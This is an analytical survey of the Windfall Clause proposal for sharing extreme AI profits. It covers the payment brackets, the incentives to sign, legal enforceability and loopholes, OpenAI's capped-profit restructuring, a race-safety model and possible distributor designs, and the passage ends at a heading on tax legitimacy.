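# Critiques of the Windfall Clause and the comparison between AI profits and taxed windfalls

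## What the Windfall Clause asks of AI firms, and whether they would sign

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company developing artificial intelligence promises, years ahead, to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A company that agrees is called a signatory, and the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on is called a distributor. The Clause defines windfall profits as annual pre-tax profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the total value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned so much. In 2018 the threshold would have been about $858 billion, nearly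 eight times the profit of Saudi Aramco, that year's most profitable company.

They were planning for a future they thought unlikely but possible, in which AI makes a handful of firms enormously rich while many people lose their work. The money could support those people, narrow the gap between shareholders and everyone else, and make the transition less turbulent. Signing would also turn a firm's ethical declarations into a legal commitment, at a time when critics were dismissing such declarations as "ethics washing". But they wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the Clause, all things considered, and they raised many of the objections discussed here themselves. They also disclosed that OpenAI had helped to fund the work and employed its lead author.

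A windfall tax is a tax on profits that a government judges to come from events outside a firm's control, such as a war that drives up the price of oil. Governments usually impose one after the profits have appeared, whether or not the firm agrees. A signatory to the Clause chooses to commit before the profits exist, and owes the money to a distributor under contract law rather than to a treasury under tax law. The trigger also differs, because the Clause's formula does not depend on whether the profits were expected, although O'Keefe and colleagues call them "unexpectedly large" in one place. A firm that had planned for its profits for decades would owe as much as one that earned the same amount by luck.

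### How much a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets how much a firm owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offered an illustrative version that works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. The right-hand column, calculated from their rates, shows the share of its total profit the firm would owe.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
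|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| Above 10% | 50% | at most about 47% |

In their worked example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060. The OECD had forecast world output of $268 trillion for that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit.

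Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so a firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar and never gains by holding profits down. The 1% bracket is mainly meant to accustom the firm and the distributor to the arrangement while the sums are small. Its rate roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Saudi Aramco would have owed about $250 million on its 2018 profit of $111 billion, while Apple, which had the second-highest profit, would have owed nothing.

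### The case for signing

Because signing is voluntary, the proposal depends on it being in a firm's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues gave several reasons why it might be. One is goodwill. Some research links corporate giving with better financial performance, although profitable firms may simply have more to give. Another is recruitment, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and some had protested against their employers' military and government contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, who found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. But this correlation across ordinary firms is weak evidence of how an AI researcher would value a promise that might fall due in forty years.

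Political risk is the strongest motive for signing. A firm that came to earn a noticeable fraction of world output, perhaps amid mass unemployment, might face heavy taxes or seizure by governments, and a prior commitment to share could reduce both risks. *The Windfall Clause* cites a precedent from the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Firms do sometimes try to protect themselves this way, though Union Minière made its offer after it had the money and could see the threat.

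Timing also strengthens the case for signing, because the goodwill would begin immediately and any payments would come much later. Even if the two were equal in size, a firm that discounts the future would value the goodwill more. If a government would have taken the money anyway, a firm that had already promised it would at least get credit for generosity.

### Why directors might be allowed to sign

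Company directors owe duties to shareholders, so they may not be free to promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that they are free to do so under the law of Delaware, the legal home of a large plurality of major American corporations. Courts there apply the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to directors who decide in good faith, on proper information and without a personal stake. Gifts must also be "reasonable", and the courts have used the federal tax limit on corporate charitable deductions, 10% of taxable income at the time of the paper, as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues found one Delaware case on the point, in which the parties disagreed over whether a donation to a museum amounted to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court approved the donation without settling the question.

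A payment from the higher brackets could go far beyond those proportions. The proposal argues that a court should judge the decision by what the directors knew on the day they signed. The relevant figure is then the expected cost, which is the payment multiplied by the chance of ever having to make it and discounted for the years in between. *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), a shorter version of the proposal, makes the same argument and uses the same analogy with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum looks absurd as pay at a company of that size, but on the day of the grant nobody knew what the options would be worth, and they were an ordinary form of compensation.

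The Windfall Clause report concludes that, under the law as it stood in 2020, a shareholder would have about three years from signing to challenge the agreement, so a later suit would probably fail. It concedes that judges might depart from precedent because the contract is so novel.

### How cheap is a signature?

The legal argument and much of the commercial one work only if the expected cost is small. To show that it is, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discounted the payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. If the payments were certain, they would have been worth $64.9 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them comes to $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug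 company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million, also in 2010 dollars.

The calculation is flawed because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1. The difference is small over one year but compounds over forty-one. Recalculated for this text by the usual method, the expected cost is about $1.08 billion, two-thirds higher than the published figure. A large technology company could still afford that, so the correction alone does little to weaken the proposal.

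The assumptions matter much more. At a discount rate of 5%, again by this text's own arithmetic, the same 1% chance costs nearly $14 billion. If the rate stays at 10% but a firm's managers see a 10% chance of the same profits, starting in nine years, the expected cost is about $228 billion, more than two hundred times the corrected figure. The shorter wait multiplies the cost by 21, and the better odds multiply it by ten. These odds are an assumption, not an estimate for any real company. But a firm could hardly tell its shareholders that the Clause costs almost nothing if it also tells investors that it may transform the world economy within a decade.

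The Delaware argument is also doubtful at $228 billion, because directors would have to point to benefits on the same scale, and better recruitment would not provide them. One change since 2020 may help. Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good alongside profit. Their directors probably have more room for generosity than those of an ordinary corporation, but no court has decided how much more for a promise like this one.

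### What a cheap promise reveals

O'Keefe and colleagues described signing the clause as a "convincing, costly signal" of a firm's intention to develop AI ethically. A costly signal is informative because an insincere firm would find it too expensive to send. But by their own figures, the expected cost in 2019 was about one and a half times one company's annual charity budget, which any firm that wanted good publicity could have afforded. Public statements of good intent are already common. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) opens by quoting Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each declaring that it works for the benefit of humanity. Signing the clause adds little to such statements, because the promised payment will almost certainly never fall due.

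The central difficulty with voluntary signing is that a windfall is improbable. This means the Clause costs firms little in expectation, which makes it lawful and attractive to sign, but it also makes a signature uninformative. As a windfall becomes more likely, a signature would mean more, but the firm would also have much more to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this. They reasoned that, because managers must look after shareholders, a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, so signing is evidence against an imminent fortune. They meant to reassure firms that feared signing would look like boasting, but their reasoning also supports critics, because it implies that most signatories would be companies that will never owe anything.

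A good reply is that the Clause can work without revealing anything. If every serious contender signs while none of them knows who will win, the winner is bound whatever its motives were, even if it thought it was unlikely to win when it signed. But this requires broad and early participation. The 2019 version of the proposal accordingly specifies that the Clause should take effect before any firm has a serious prospect of extreme profits, and the 2020 version warned that "the clock is ticking".

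Even a likely winner may still have reason to sign. By the same method, a 10% chance of $5 trillion a year, starting in nine years, is worth about $2.3 trillion, so the $228 billion is about a tenth of what the firm stands to gain. That share is the same whatever the firm's odds. The risk of expropriation also grows with the windfall, and a firm close to one might reasonably pay a tenth of it for political safety, if signing really bought safety. O'Keefe and colleagues could not promise that it would, because a private contract cannot stop a legislature from taxing the same profits, nor did they want it to. They suggested that the Clause could give way to a suitable tax, so that a firm need not pay both in full. In a later model of the race between AI firms, signing is also rational under some conditions.

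They also suggest setting a lower schedule for firms that have better prospects when they sign. That would keep the expected cost equal across firms, but the firm most likely to earn a windfall would give away almost none of it. Its 20% rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring the $228 billion down to the corrected figure of $1.08 billion.

*The Windfall Clause* also addresses how a promise that costs the firm so little can be worth so much to the public. The explanation is partly that shareholders discount distant payments steeply, while the public has no reason to treat a lasting concentration of wealth as a minor evil merely because it is decades away. The paper adds that some benefits require no payment, since people may worry less about AI if they know that the winners have promised to share. The point about discounting is sound as far as it goes, but the reassurance depends on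 people believing that the firm will keep its word.

### Whether investors would go elsewhere

If two firms have equal prospects and only one has signed the Windfall Clause, investors can expect a higher return from the other. Capital would then flow to the firm that hasn't signed, and the firm that was willing to share would fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern. It is awkward for their proposal because the Clause would then make a public-spirited firm less likely to win.

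Their best answer was to pay the distributor in non-voting shares instead of cash. The firm could grant it stock options, or bonds that convert into shares once windfall profits arrive. The firm could then raise money by issuing new preferred shares, whose holders would be paid from the windfall before the distributor and so would have less reason to object to the Clause. This might require amending the company's charter.

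The arrangement protects fundraising but moves the burden onto existing shareholders and the distributor. Frontier AI firms raise capital repeatedly. If each new round ranks ahead of the distributor, the distributor's claim on the windfall keeps shrinking, and a firm could make its promise nearly worthless without breaking it. A limit on such share issues would protect the distributor but bring back some of the original disadvantage in fundraising. The Windfall Clause report called for careful economic analysis of these incentives and accepted that the Clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid perverse ones.

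### The record so far

No major AI company signed in the first years. In May 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), with a deadline of 2025. Its 121 forecasters together put the chance at 1%, and the site resolved it as "No" in February 2025. No one appears to have signed between then and December 2026, although a private contract could have gone unnoticed. The lack of signatories fits the objection that likely winners will not sign, but it fits equally well with simple neglect of an academic proposal that its own authors had called unfinished.

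Firms have made other kinds of promises. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, before the Clause was published in full. The closest recent parallel is a fund that Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approve, and its board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered payment in shares, and thought a schedule tied to market value "especially promising" because a firm cannot easily push its value down without upsetting shareholders.

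*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make its 5% pledge worth nearly $50 billion on paper. That counts against the idea that a firm with real prospects will promise only what costs it nothing. Anthropic also made the pledge while preparing to sell shares to the public, which bears on the fear that such promises drive investors away. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told the reporters that an announcement at this stage helps investors "know what they're buying". The 2020 proposal includes an older precedent from Google, which announced before its 2004 flotation that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and followed through the next year.

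Anthropic's fund is still not a Windfall Clause. Later additions are at the board's discretion, so growth alone does not oblige Anthropic to add anything. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so no independent distributor has a contract to enforce. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he saw the announcement as more a statement of future intent than a present act, made in service of "yet-to-be-specified wider goals".

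Other pledges and proposals are less like the Windfall Clause. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), but this is a personal commitment that doesn't cover other shareholders' profits. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to the public. The proposal does not oblige OpenAI to give up a fixed share of its own profits.

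## Whether a signed promise would be kept once it cost trillions

A firm that signs the Windfall Clause early gives up very little, but if a windfall comes, it could owe trillions of dollars a year. In a 2020 critique that became public in 2022, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that such a firm could far outspend the people who drafted the contract. The drafters must write it before any windfall exists, on a budget suited to something that will probably never happen, while the firm can later use the windfall itself to fight the contract. In Leike's example, a firm that makes $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the Clause for that year alone. If the drafters had $10 million, the firm could spend a million times as much.

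Leike looked for legal fights as lopsided as this and found none, so courts are untested against such a gap in spending. When American states sued the tobacco companies, the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. To produce Leike's ratio, which he said was based on invented figures, the companies would have had to defend themselves on less than $8,000. The McLibel case came closer. In 1990 McDonald's sued two campaigners who had almost no money over a leaflet, and reportedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000 or so, a ratio below a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that they had not had a fair trial, partly because they had no legal aid.

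The $10 trillion figure is too high because the Clause takes only part of the profit. Under the illustrative windfall function, a firm earning $11 trillion when world output is $85 trillion would owe about $2.8 trillion, and it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying the Clause. That cuts the ratio to 280,000 to one, still far beyond any precedent.

A better reply is that Leike compares the firm's budget for litigation with the drafters' budget for writing. By the time of a dispute, the distributor would hold a claim worth trillions and could hire lawyers for a share of the winnings, as the states did in the tobacco case. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees. And once both sides have excellent lawyers and all the evidence, another billion dollars buys little. This reply works best if a single well-funded distributor,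 or a state, holds the claim, because millions of separate beneficiaries would struggle to act together. But money spent later cannot fix the wording, and the firm may have decades to find a gap in a text that nobody can amend without its consent.

### Loopholes

A company could avoid paying by letting a parent, subsidiary or sister company that never signed earn the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the contract bind the parent and count every subsidiary's profits, wherever they arise. Accounting rules already require a parent company to include its majority-owned subsidiaries in its consolidated accounts. American multinationals still escaped tax for a long time because tax on their foreign earnings fell due only when they brought the money home. The Clause need not contain that exception.

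This covers companies within a corporate group but not their business partners. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that a 2025 deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models through 2032. If OpenAI had signed the Clause and Microsoft had not, Microsoft's own profits from those models would have fallen outside it, even without any intent to evade it.

A firm might also pay the windfall to its shareholders before the distributor could collect. That would be unlawful if the Clause were legally binding when the payment fell due, because a company can pay dividends only out of its surplus, after allowing for its debts. O'Keefe and colleagues were confident that the Clause would be binding. American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities, and a distributor that took on duties in return, such as publicising the firm's gifts, would have an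 ordinary contract. Small payments in the 1% bracket would be further evidence that the firm meant to be bound. But if the promise is binding only because others relied on it, the rule O'Keefe and colleagues cite lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires".

A more promising way to avoid paying is to sell the AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit. If the Clause would take two-thirds of the AI's value, it would also take two-thirds of the price, so the shareholders would lose money on any sale below full value.

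But the sale price may be far below what the AI later turns out to be worth. Suppose a controlling shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, while outsiders find this absurd. The firm sells the division for $50 billion in the buyer's shares and passes those shares to its own shareholders. With world output at $85 trillion, the clause requires no payment on profits up to $85 billion, so a firm with no other profit that year would owe nothing. Its shareholders would still own part of the division through the buyer. The sale would probably breach the firm's duty to perform the contract in good faith, but the distributor would have to prove what the firm knew.

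Finally, a firm could hold its profits down by spending more. Under the bracket system, a signatory never gains by wasting money, but it can still gain by spending on things it values. In the top bracket, a dollar of declared profit leaves shareholders with 50 cents, so they would be better off if the firm spent that dollar on a research project worth 60 cents to them. A firm that reinvested everything could grow more powerful for years and owe nothing. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) recounts that the company warned its investors it might reinvest all its cash flow in research. The distributor could ask for limits on spending, but O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to remain free to reinvest so that they could compete.

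The answers on early sales and on spending are the weakest, because they leave the distributor disputing a firm's business judgement. Company law and published accounts go a long way towards settling the other two cases. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that there were other ways to avoid paying that they had not addressed.

### If the firm is stronger than the courts

A firm that owed money under the Clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers, or use its own AI to win every case. They proposed choosing courts with a strong record and wide reach, and giving the distributor both a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation.

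These measures are all contract terms or legal rights, so they fail if the firm can ignore the courts. They would help more against a firm that is merely rich and well advised. The Clause would also reduce the firm's power a little, but only if the firm paid. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that no contract could solve this problem, and noted that the problem threatens much more than the Clause. A government strong enough to discipline the firm could enforce the promise, but might have little desire to if most of the money were going abroad.

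### What a court would award

Even an independent court might give the distributor much less than the firm had promised. In English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages that put the injured party in the position it would have been in had the contract been performed. Other common-law countries have broadly similar rules. When the loss depends on something that might have happened, judges estimate how likely it was. But they ignore chances that are no more than "remote speculation", as the Court of Appeal put it in *Parabola Investments v Browallia Cal* (2010).

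A judge might well put a future windfall in that category. The distributor would have to use technical evidence that the firm controls to show that a particular piece of software was likely to earn more than 1% of world output. Courts also generally value a loss at the date of the breach, when the windfall might still look fanciful. This problem doesn't arise if the firm has already earned the profits and refuses to pay. It is most serious when the firm breaks the contract early, for instance by selling the AI cheaply.

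The distributor could instead ask the court to order the firm to carry out the contract, a remedy called specific performance. Judges have discretion over it and usually refuse if damages would be adequate, which they may well be when the promise is to pay money. They will not grant it at all if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise. They also will not make the firm break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so a completed sale would probably stand. They can disregard a sham company that the firm set up to avoid its obligations, but a sale to a real buyer is much harder to challenge.

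A shareholder might also ask a court to stop the firm from paying. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a Delaware court would refuse, because stopping payment would take away an innocent third party's contractual rights. They cite a 2012 dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso. The judge thought the shareholders would probably win their argument but declined to rewrite the contract at the buyer's expense.

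### When breaking the promise pays

Lawyers and economists speak of efficient breach when breaking a contract is expected to cost less than keeping it. Leaving aside reputation and politics, a firm gains by breaking the Clause if:

**chance of losing in court × damages + legal fees < sum owed**

The firm that owes $2.8 trillion could refuse to pay and spend $50 billion on lawyers, win or lose. If it had a 50% chance of losing and then having to pay in full, refusing would cost it $1.45 trillion on average, which is $1.35 trillion less than paying. Paying would be cheaper only if its chance of losing were above 98%.

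Legal fees are much of what deters a breach in an ordinary dispute. Someone who owes $1 million and would spend $200,000 on lawyers should pay if the chance of losing is above 80%. When the debt runs to trillions, even enormous fees hardly affect the decision. A 50% chance of winning is probably too generous to a firm whose accounts already show the profits. If the firm breaches before the profits appear, though, a sceptical court may set the damages near zero, so the firm risks little beyond its fees.

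Reputation and politics could reverse the result. The main commercial reason to sign was protection against seizure or punitive taxes, and a firm that openly broke its promise would lose that protection. In this example, a one-in-seven chance that a government would respond by taking the whole year's profit would cancel out the gain from breaking the promise. The threat would do much less to deter a quiet early sale, because few people would notice it.

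Better drafting could help in several ways:

- **Payment in a special class of shares.** English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. But the shares would be worth little if the firm had already sold its valuable AI.
- **Valuation by experts.** The contract could let a panel estimate the chance of a windfall, and courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the firm would press for sceptical experts, and would know more about its own prospects than any of them.
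- **An agreed statement that a windfall is not "remote speculation".** This might stop the firm from arguing otherwise in court. A judge could strike the statement out as a penalty if it led to damages out of all proportion to the distributor's legitimate interest.

Regular disclosure to the distributor would make a breach easier to prove, though few AI firms would welcome the monitoring. None of these measures would reliably undo a sale to an honest buyer.

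### OpenAI's capped profit

The nearest real test of such a promise is OpenAI's. It created a "capped-profit" company under the control of its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns would stop at a multiple agreed in advance, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. The multiple was 100 for first-round investors, and OpenAI expected to set it lower for later rounds. OpenAI also included the reservation in its announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

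OpenAI's profit cap changed over time. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits", in line with the original plan. But *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would allow the 100-fold cap to rise, according to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*. *Four predictions* also points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its $300 billion valuation in 2025 would already have brought the first investors to their cap.

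In May 2025 OpenAI decided to drop the caps. Altman explained in a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025), that they "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Competition does little to explain dropping the 100-fold cap, since it makes such returns less likely and so makes the cap cheaper to keep. It is a more persuasive reason for dropping the single-digit caps on later investors, who could reach them through ordinary success. OpenAI's lawyers also told California's attorney general that month that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

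OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that grants it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not say how many shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

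Critics say OpenAI abandoned its promise as the promise became valuable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose members include a former OpenAI employee, was more cautious. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the nonprofit's new stake with the old one, which was reportedly about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps. It concluded that outsiders could not value the exchange properly without the details of the caps and the warrant.

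OpenAI's supporters can reply that the nonprofit gave up an uncertain claim for a large and immediate stake. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the capped claims added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion under the old arrangement, and would now get $130 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion before, and would now get $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. The nonprofit gets more from the stake if the total payout is below about $1.3 trillion. Above that, in the range the Windfall Clause is meant for, it would have received more under the old promise, unless the warrant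 makes up the difference.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the exchange. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired its own financial adviser and aimed, among other things, to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), California agreed not to object provided the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. But California relied on information from OpenAI, and neither document gives a value for the rights the nonprofit gave up.

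The California memorandum resembles a Windfall Clause more closely than the caps did, because it binds OpenAI to an outside party, names a court for disputes and cannot end unless both sides agree. But it mainly protects the nonprofit's control and mission, and sets no minimum for the nonprofit's financial stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of shares would let the nonprofit control the board even if it sold its 26% stake.

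The caps had no independent distributor to defend them. The nonprofit was entitled to the excess profits, but its board also controlled the company that wanted to remove the caps, and it approved the new terms unanimously. Outsiders had few ways to object. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued over OpenAI's broader mission and lost (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

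Under a Windfall Clause, the distributor could have refused to release the firm or demanded a higher price. It might still have agreed to a similar change, because if investors would fund the firm only on new terms, refusing could leave the distributor with an enforceable claim on a company that never earns a windfall. If it had agreed, a court would have no breach to remedy.

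## Who would control the money, and whether a tax would be more legitimate

The Windfall Clause might make AI development safer even before any firm pays out money under it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reached this conclusion with a mathematical model of firms racing to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. They adapted it from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Precautions slow a firm down, so each firm is tempted to skimp on them, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that ruins everyone. If the firms have agreed to share the prize, each loses less by being beaten and has less reason to skimp on precautions.

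### How sharing the prize could make a race safer

Each firm in the model has a capability, which measures how fast it could develop the AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Enmity, written e, measures how bad a firm finds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Donation enmity measures, on the same scale, how bad a firm finds it when the prize money is given away through the Clause. The pledged share, t, is the fraction of the prize the winner gives away.

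Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.25, which leaves it a 25% chance of enjoying the full prize. If the rival accepts defeat, there is a 50% chance that the leader wins safely, which the rival values at half the prize, so both options are worth the same to the rival. If the leader were any safer, the rival would do better by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

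A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gives everything away, both firms get the same benefit whoever wins, and neither gains by hurrying. The paper's standard example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. By its formulas, the average risk of disaster is about 23% without a Clause and zero with a full pledge, and firms are better off accepting that pledge if their donation enmity is at most about 0.4. With five firms, the risk rises to 45% and the limit to 0.67. The race is then so dangerous that firms would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory.

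These results depend on several assumptions:

- Every competitor signs, because the Clause takes effect only if all of them do.
- The winner pays what it promised.
- One firm takes the whole prize.
- No firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and a disaster hurts all firms equally.

Bova and colleagues argued that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Firms that already know their positions can also agree on a smaller pledge. In the example with a lead of 0.25, a pledge of 56% is enough for full safety if donation enmity is 0.2. But a leader that is far enough ahead will be fully safe without any Clause, so its pledge would give away money without adding any safety. By this text's calculation, that happens in 56% of races in the standard example. If the firms had made a full pledge and donation enmity were 0.4, the leader would prefer to have no Clause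 in 72% of races, and only enforcement would then make it keep its promise.

### If the winner picks the causes

The model gives every firm the same donation enmity, so its winners and losers feel the same way about where the money goes. Critics of the Clause doubt that real firms would, because the winning firm's chief executive might end up choosing the causes.

A company's profits normally belong to its shareholders, who include pension funds and index funds that invest for millions of people. The chief executive may own only a few per cent. If management directed the donations, the Clause would let one person or a small group decide how to give away up to half of the firm's highest profits. They could not spend the money on themselves, but they could use it to promote their political views as philanthropy. To someone who already has more than they can spend, that may be worth nearly as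 much as owning the money. Both the chief executive and a rival would then have more reason to race, because the rival would gain less from any shares they held in the winner and might watch an opponent spend trillions on causes they detest.

O'Keefe and colleagues never proposed this. All three of the distributors they sketched are separate from the firm and receive its payments automatically. But management would probably have a large say in who ran the distributor and what it was for. The 2020 report allows for this, suggesting that letting firms influence the spending could help win their support. Recent practice also supports the critics. Anthropic wholly owns the fund it announced in October 2026, and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company too. Oversight by the firm's own board might prevent gross abuses, but founders often dominate their boards.

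The model can show where the two sides part if it allows winners and losers to feel differently. The following extension is this text's own and does not appear in the 2021 paper. Let w be the winner's donation enmity and l the loser's. The winner's safety is then its lead divided by an effective enmity, again up to a maximum of 1:

**effective enmity = 1 − [1 − e + t(e − l)] / (1 − tw)**

The term in square brackets is the value of a rival's safe victory to the loser, and 1 − tw is the value of a safe victory to the winner. The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, with invented values for w and l.

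| Arrangement | w | l | Effective enmity | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Clause | n/a | n/a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the prize goes to a neutral fund | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Half the prize goes to a fund the winner controls | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The same Clause nearly removes the danger in one case and increases it in the other. The formula implies that a pledge of any size lowers safety if l is greater than e + w(1 − e). For a fund that the winner controls completely, w is 0, so a pledge lowers safety if rivals would rather the winner's shareholders kept the money than have its chief executive give it away. If w and l are equal, the Clause can never lower safety, which is why the problem could not appear in the original model.

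Nobody has measured how AI executives feel about each other's philanthropy, but the remedy doesn't depend on exact figures. All signatories should name the same beneficiaries in advance, choosing ones that the losers would find about as acceptable as the winner does.

### Three designs for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues offered their designs as rough sketches. They wanted a distributor to spend money effectively, be accountable for its decisions, seem legitimate to the people it serves, and be acceptable to firms, but warned that these aims can conflict.

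In the proposed Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, managers with expertise in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the most cost-effective projects they could find. The main danger is that a government or a firm would corrupt these managers. They would therefore come from different countries and be barred from approving grants that mainly benefit their own. Several managers would have to approve each grant by anonymous vote, and a cap on each grant would limit the damage from a single corrupt decision. The fund could also give an outside party the right to sue its managers, an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

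The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. The trustees would have legal duties to all of them, and setting up trusts in several countries would make it harder for one government to seize the money. If the trust only paid out equal shares, it would leave the least room for anyone's favourite causes, so a firm that lost the race would have less to fear from it. But the shares would be small. The $488 billion owed by the firm in the 2060 example comes to about $49 a year for each of ten billion people. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than giving people cash.

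The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals in areas such as health and infrastructure. An oversight body would divide the money among the teams and could spend it only on them. Governments, development experts, elected representatives and AI firms might have seats on that body. This design is the most open to the critics' objection, because firms with seats would help direct the money, and firms could meet part of their obligation by donating their own services if a team asked for them.

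Most of these safeguards restrain a distributor once it exists. They do less to stop a firm from choosing sympathetic managers at the start, when few outsiders would be paying attention because a windfall still seemed remote. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested electing some of the decision-makers by popular vote and giving individuals the right to challenge the spending in court. Those measures would give the public real influence, but a private charity would find it very hard to run a fair worldwide election.

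### The democratic case for a tax

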